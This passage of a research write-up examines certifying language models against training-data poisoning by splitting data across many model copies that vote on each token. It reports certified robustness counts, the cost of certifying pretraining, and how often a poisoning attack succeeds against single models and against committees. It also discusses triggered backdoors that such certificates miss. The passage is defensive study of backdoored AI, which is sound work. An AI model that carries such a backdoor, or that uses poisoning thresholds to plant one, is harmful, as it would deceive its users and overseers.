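Voting is harder to apply to text than to labels, because a change in one token affects all the tokens after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, have the models vote on each token before any of them continues. They distinguish between guaranteeing that nothing in the answer changes and guaranteeing that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. The second guarantee is easier to give, because the attacker has to move enough votes to one specific answer.

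Their largest test used an agent that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples among 500 copies of a billion-parameter model. In the median test case, no attacker who changed fewer than 249 examples could make the agent issue a different valid call. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, although running all the copies in parallel would remove most of the delay.

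Guarantees for free text are much weaker. Plain voting among 20 copies of a similar model trained on human preferences guaranteed, on average, only the first 6.1 tokens of an answer against one changed example, and 0.5 tokens against nine.

The count of 249 is close to 250, but it applies to fine-tuning examples. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining would be in every one of them. Ghitu and Wicker also leave triggered backdoors as an open problem. A certificate for an ordinary prompt doesn't cover the same prompt with a trigger added, because the models may vote differently on it.

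To certify a model against 250 poisoned documents in pretraining, a developer would need about 500 separately pretrained models. Splitting the 5.93 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 mix among 501 models would give each about 12 billion tokens, which is Chinchilla-optimal for only 600 million parameters. Running all 501 would take over 40 times as much computing as running one model with 7 billion parameters. Even then, the certificate would cover all 250 documents only if the models voted unanimously. If 80% of the models agreed and the rest all chose the same alternative, the developer would need about 830 models.

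These numbers are so high because the proof assumes that one poisoned document is enough to control a model. The experiments suggest it takes between 100 and 250. If 250 documents are spread over just three models, each gets about 83, which is probably too few for a backdoor. Splitting the data leaves ε the same in every part but divides m by the number of parts, so it should weaken an attack that depends on the count. In a test by Ghitu and Wicker, an attack on 10% of the preference data succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against a committee of 20. The smaller count per model may explain part of this drop, though voting also suppresses answers that each model gives only some of the time.

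A tighter certificate would have to prove how much poison each model can withstand. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) does this for attackers who only change labels, and gets stronger guarantees from far fewer models. The method relies on exact calculations for very wide neural networks. No comparable proof exists for a pretrained language model, so a developer who trained three models instead of 500 would rely on the threshold found in experiments.
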